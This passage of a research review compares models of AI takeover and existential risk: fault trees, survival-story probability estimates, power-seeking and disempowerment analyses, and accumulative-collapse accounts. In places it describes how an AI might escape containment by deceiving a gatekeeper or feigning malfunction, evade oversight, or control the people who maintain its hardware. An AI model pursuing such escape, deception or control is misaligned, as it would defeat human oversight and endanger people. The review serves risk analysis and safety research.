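Barrett and Baum's tree places physical influence under "containment fails". They define containment as any measure that stops an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so once containment has failed, the AI has that advantage by definition. One branch covers an AI escaping its containment, for example by tricking a gatekeeper or pretending to malfunction, but no branch covers finding money, workers or a laboratory afterwards. The tree therefore doesn't separately represent the sceptics' main objection, that an escaped AI would still be a long way from physical power.

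Barrett and Baum are also inconsistent about the containment gate. They write that containment fails if either limits on self-improvement or measures to contain the finished superintelligence fail, but their explanation in the next sentence requires both to fail. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, containment would fail 75% of the time with an OR gate and 25% with an AND gate. They deliberately label the gates for some of the measures meant to make an AI's goals safe "AND/OR?", because nobody knows whether one measure is enough or all of them are necessary.

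The tree has no probabilities, so readers cannot use it to rank the routes. Barrett and Baum intended others to add the numbers. Herrington presents a similar, recent tool in *We made a map of the doom debate*. It arranges threats from AI as a tree, lets readers enter their own probabilities, and shows how much the total changes when they revise an assumption.

An event tree, a different kind of diagram, might suit physical routes better. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that an event tree starts with an initial event, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches forward each time a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. For an escaped AI, the first event would be the escape. The tree would then branch on whether a bank notices the false identity, whether a landlord checks the tenant, and whether a worker calls the police.

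### Which barriers would have to hold

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round. People who doubt AI risk usually ask for a convincing account of how AI would destroy humanity. The three philosophers ask the doubters for a convincing account of how humanity survives, and they consider four:

1. **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
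2. **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

Humanity survives if any one of these happens. To estimate the chance that none does, the philosophers ask how likely each story is to fail if the ones before it have failed, and multiply:

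$$P(\text{doom}) = P(\bar T)\,P(\bar C \mid \bar T)\,P(\bar A \mid \bar T \cap \bar C)\,P(\bar O \mid \bar T \cap \bar C \cap \bar A)$$

Here $\bar T$ means that there is no technical plateau, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. The table gives their results for five imaginary people. The middle columns show the chance that each story comes true if the earlier ones have failed.

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
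|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that people need to be very confident in these stories to dismiss the risk. They think each story faces its own serious challenge. For example, a ban requires countries to give up the benefits of a race, and oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. That long period makes the results hard to compare with estimates for this century.

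Each probability must be estimated given the earlier failures. If a ban fails because governments are desperate to win a race, the same race will probably weaken oversight, so the estimated chance that oversight succeeds should be lower too. Someone who gives every story the same 50% has probably not made that adjustment.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define an extremely powerful AI as one with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, and they do not compare the means it might use, such as weapons, a virus or gradual economic displacement. Under this definition, any doubt about physical reach belongs under the technical plateau. Yet their case against that plateau is mostly that AI keeps getting more capable and attracts a great deal of talent and money. A reader could accept both points and still doubt that an AI could get physical work done, such as having a workshop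 built.

The philosopher Leonard Dung identified the general problem that a story affects the estimate only if somebody thinks about it while choosing the numbers, even when the set of stories is defined broadly enough to cover every possible way to survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AIs, where none can take over because the others would stop it. Nobody oversees these AIs in the usual sense, and they need not share human goals.

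The same could be true of the physical barriers. If the moderate optimist had not considered them, and now gives them a 50% chance of saving humanity if the other four barriers fail, the estimate for doom drops from 6% to 3%.

Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because a list of them may leave out ways to survive. Ordinary arguments about how AI could destroy humanity give a lower bound, since the ways to die that they list may also be incomplete. He recommends making both estimates. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. The same method also suits an AI's physical routes. One person could estimate the chance that at least one listed route works, and another could estimate the chance that every listed obstacle fails to stop the AI.

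In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the world of many AIs as a fifth story and agree in principle that their figure is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They argue that you can estimate fairly reliably whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons they might stay away, even though some other reason is possible. But a list of reasons why a superintelligence might fail to take over is more likely to have gaps, because people have a lot of experience of friends missing parties and none of superintelligences failing to take over.

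They also warn that many AIs may not be safer than one. If the AIs bargain with each other, those that care about people might secure them a share of the world's resources. If the AIs fight, or if a hostile AI can easily destroy humanity before the friendly ones stop it, people may do worse. That last possibility depends on physical reach, which the four stories leave out.

By contrast, Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give doom a higher probability than the model first suggests, because of how the layers are related. He also distinguishes risk, where the probabilities mean something, from uncertainty, where they may not. The starting assumptions greatly affect the result. For example, someone who knows nothing gets about a 6% chance of doom by giving each of the four stories a 50% chance, but 20% by treating the five possible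 endings, four survivals and one doom, as equally likely.

### When an AI's gain is people's loss

Most writers on takeover try to show that AI could gain a great deal of power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes that it does and asks whether people would lose theirs. The answer depends on the kind of power. An AI can gain power *to* do things without reducing anyone else's, for example by paying for a machine shop that nobody else wanted. Power *over* people comes at their expense. The usual argument that AI would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, concerns power *to* do things.

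Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose out. An AI might dominate them by exercising illegitimate power over them. It might leave them unable to get what they need for a decent life. Or humanity might lose its say in how civilisation develops, even if daily life remained comfortable.

The last two require much more from the AI, at least on a large scale. An AI with a limited goal needs limited resources, and it could pay people for their labour. It could protect itself by keeping a few dangerous technologies away from people, as governments already do. To deprive people of a decent life, it would need to want nearly everything and be able to take it. Bales thinks this is most likely if the AI's goals cover vast scales and long periods, so that more resources are always better.

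The AI would also need a reason to prefer force to trade. If it attacks, people may fight back with the AIs they still control, and other AIs might join them. Trade may be the better choice for an AI that is only somewhat stronger than its opponents.

An AI far stronger than everyone else would have less to fear from a fight, but also less reason to rule people, since it would neither need their work nor worry about their resistance. Bales is unsure whether there is a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI can overpower people but still has something to gain or fear from them. The evidence on power, chips and repair makes such a zone seem fairly likely. An AI could become superb at planning and persuasion years before robots could maintain its computers, and during that time it would have a strong reason to control the people who maintain them.

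Above that zone, an AI with unlimited goals could still ruin people by taking the resources they live on. Everyone could die without extinction being the AI's aim, which also casts doubt on RAND's first requirement. But the AI would have to be able to seize almost everything, so Bales finds the most radical outcomes plausible only if AI becomes extremely powerful. Bales considers the case for that speculative. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about how capable and ambitious AI will be, their conclusion follows fairly well, but nobody has established that they are right about this.

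Bales does not examine how an AI would get its power, and sets aside what many AIs with modest goals might do in combination.

### Influence that builds up without a plan

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual picture of a "decisive" catastrophe, in which an extremely capable AI causes one sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken the systems that society depends on, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from. These harms include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, and they can make each other worse. For instance, people who no longer trust official information are harder to help after a cyberattack.

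Researchers who study "polycrises" describe a similar process without giving AI a special role. In a 2024 paper, Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and their colleagues explained a crisis as a slow build-up of stress followed by a sudden trigger. Crises in different systems can become entangled if the systems share a source of stress, if one crisis sets off another, or if each keeps making the other worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* applies similar reasoning to AI in biology, cyber operations, nuclear weapons and the military, and argues that the danger comes from how risks in these areas interact.

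*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, argues that humanity could lose power without any AI planning it or even wanting power. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve people. The changes reinforce each other. Companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for rules that suit them, and a government that taxes those companies depends less on its voters. In a response published by Imagining the Digital Future, one of the co-authors wrote that humanity could lose all its power and die out either this way or through a sudden attack by a rogue AI.

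In the accumulative crises these accounts describe, no single AI deliberately combines the channels. An AI that did could use each channel to supply what another lacks, and switch when one failed. Without that planning, there is no reason to expect the separate influences to fit together, and some will cancel out. But there is also no secret to discover, because companies automate departments openly and legally, and arresting a conspirator or freezing an account would not stop the process.

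Dependence also has a different effect. When an AI needs only one route to work, shared causes usually lower its chances. When a collapse requires several things to go wrong together, shared causes can make it much more likely. If $n$ independent disruptions each have probability $p$ in a given year, the chance of at least $k$ of them is

$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

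An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether somebody means that *one* channel will be enough or that *several* will combine. Ten disruptions each have a 20% chance of occurring in a given year, and society can cope with four but not five. If the disruptions are independent, five or more occur in about 3% of years. If instead each has a 60% chance in one year out of five and a 10% chance in the other years, the average is still 20%, but five or more occur in 17% of years. The chance of at least one disruption, however, falls from 89% to 72%.

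The accumulative accounts are hard to test, because almost any bad news about AI can count as another step towards collapse and nobody knows where the threshold is. Societies also recover and adapt between shocks. Kulveit's process has another limit, because people keep some influence as long as AI needs them to run its power stations and chip factories.

### Levels of influence and dependence compared

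The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts from many countries wrote for governments, lists three abilities an AI would need for people to lose control of it: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans, and stopping its developers and others from taking countermeasures. The report concluded in February 2026 that current systems showed early signs of these abilities but fell well short of what loss of control would take. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the UK AI Security Institute has found them harder to monitor, so that conclusion needs updating, particularly on evading oversight.

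RAND's list overlaps with this one on avoiding detection. The main difference is that RAND's list includes the ability to survive without people, which makes sense for extinction. But an AI could escape human control while still depending on human workers, as long as they kept working.

| Study | Outcome and level of influence | Treatment of dependence | Treatment of physical routes |
|---|---|---|---|
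| RAND | Extinction, the extreme of catastrophic damage | Lists requirements common to all scenarios, but mostly judges each scenario alone | Examines three |
| Barrett and Baum | Catastrophe after an AI gains the means of lasting control | Shows which conditions must combine, without probabilities | Assumes that an uncontained superintelligence has one |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of human autonomy | Multiplies conditional probabilities | Leaves them out |
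| Bales | Mainly lasting control | Lists the claims involved without combining them | Assumes that AI gains power |
| Kasirzadeh | Collapse, a form of catastrophic damage | Makes interaction the cause of the disaster | Works through weakened institutions |

RAND's study deals most directly with physical means but gives no probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues deal most directly with probability, but their calculation skips the physical steps, so neither study adds much to the other. RAND's "very hard" can't be treated as a low value for one of the barriers Cappelen and colleagues describe, because their definition of doom includes outcomes that leave many people alive.

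None of these studies estimates how likely an AI is to reach the lower levels of influence, where evidence would be easiest to collect. A useful next study could start with an event tree for a modest goal, such as an AI keeping a workshop open for a year without a company's support. Researchers could test many of the tree's branches separately, with the consent of the businesses involved, and record which failures tend to happen together.
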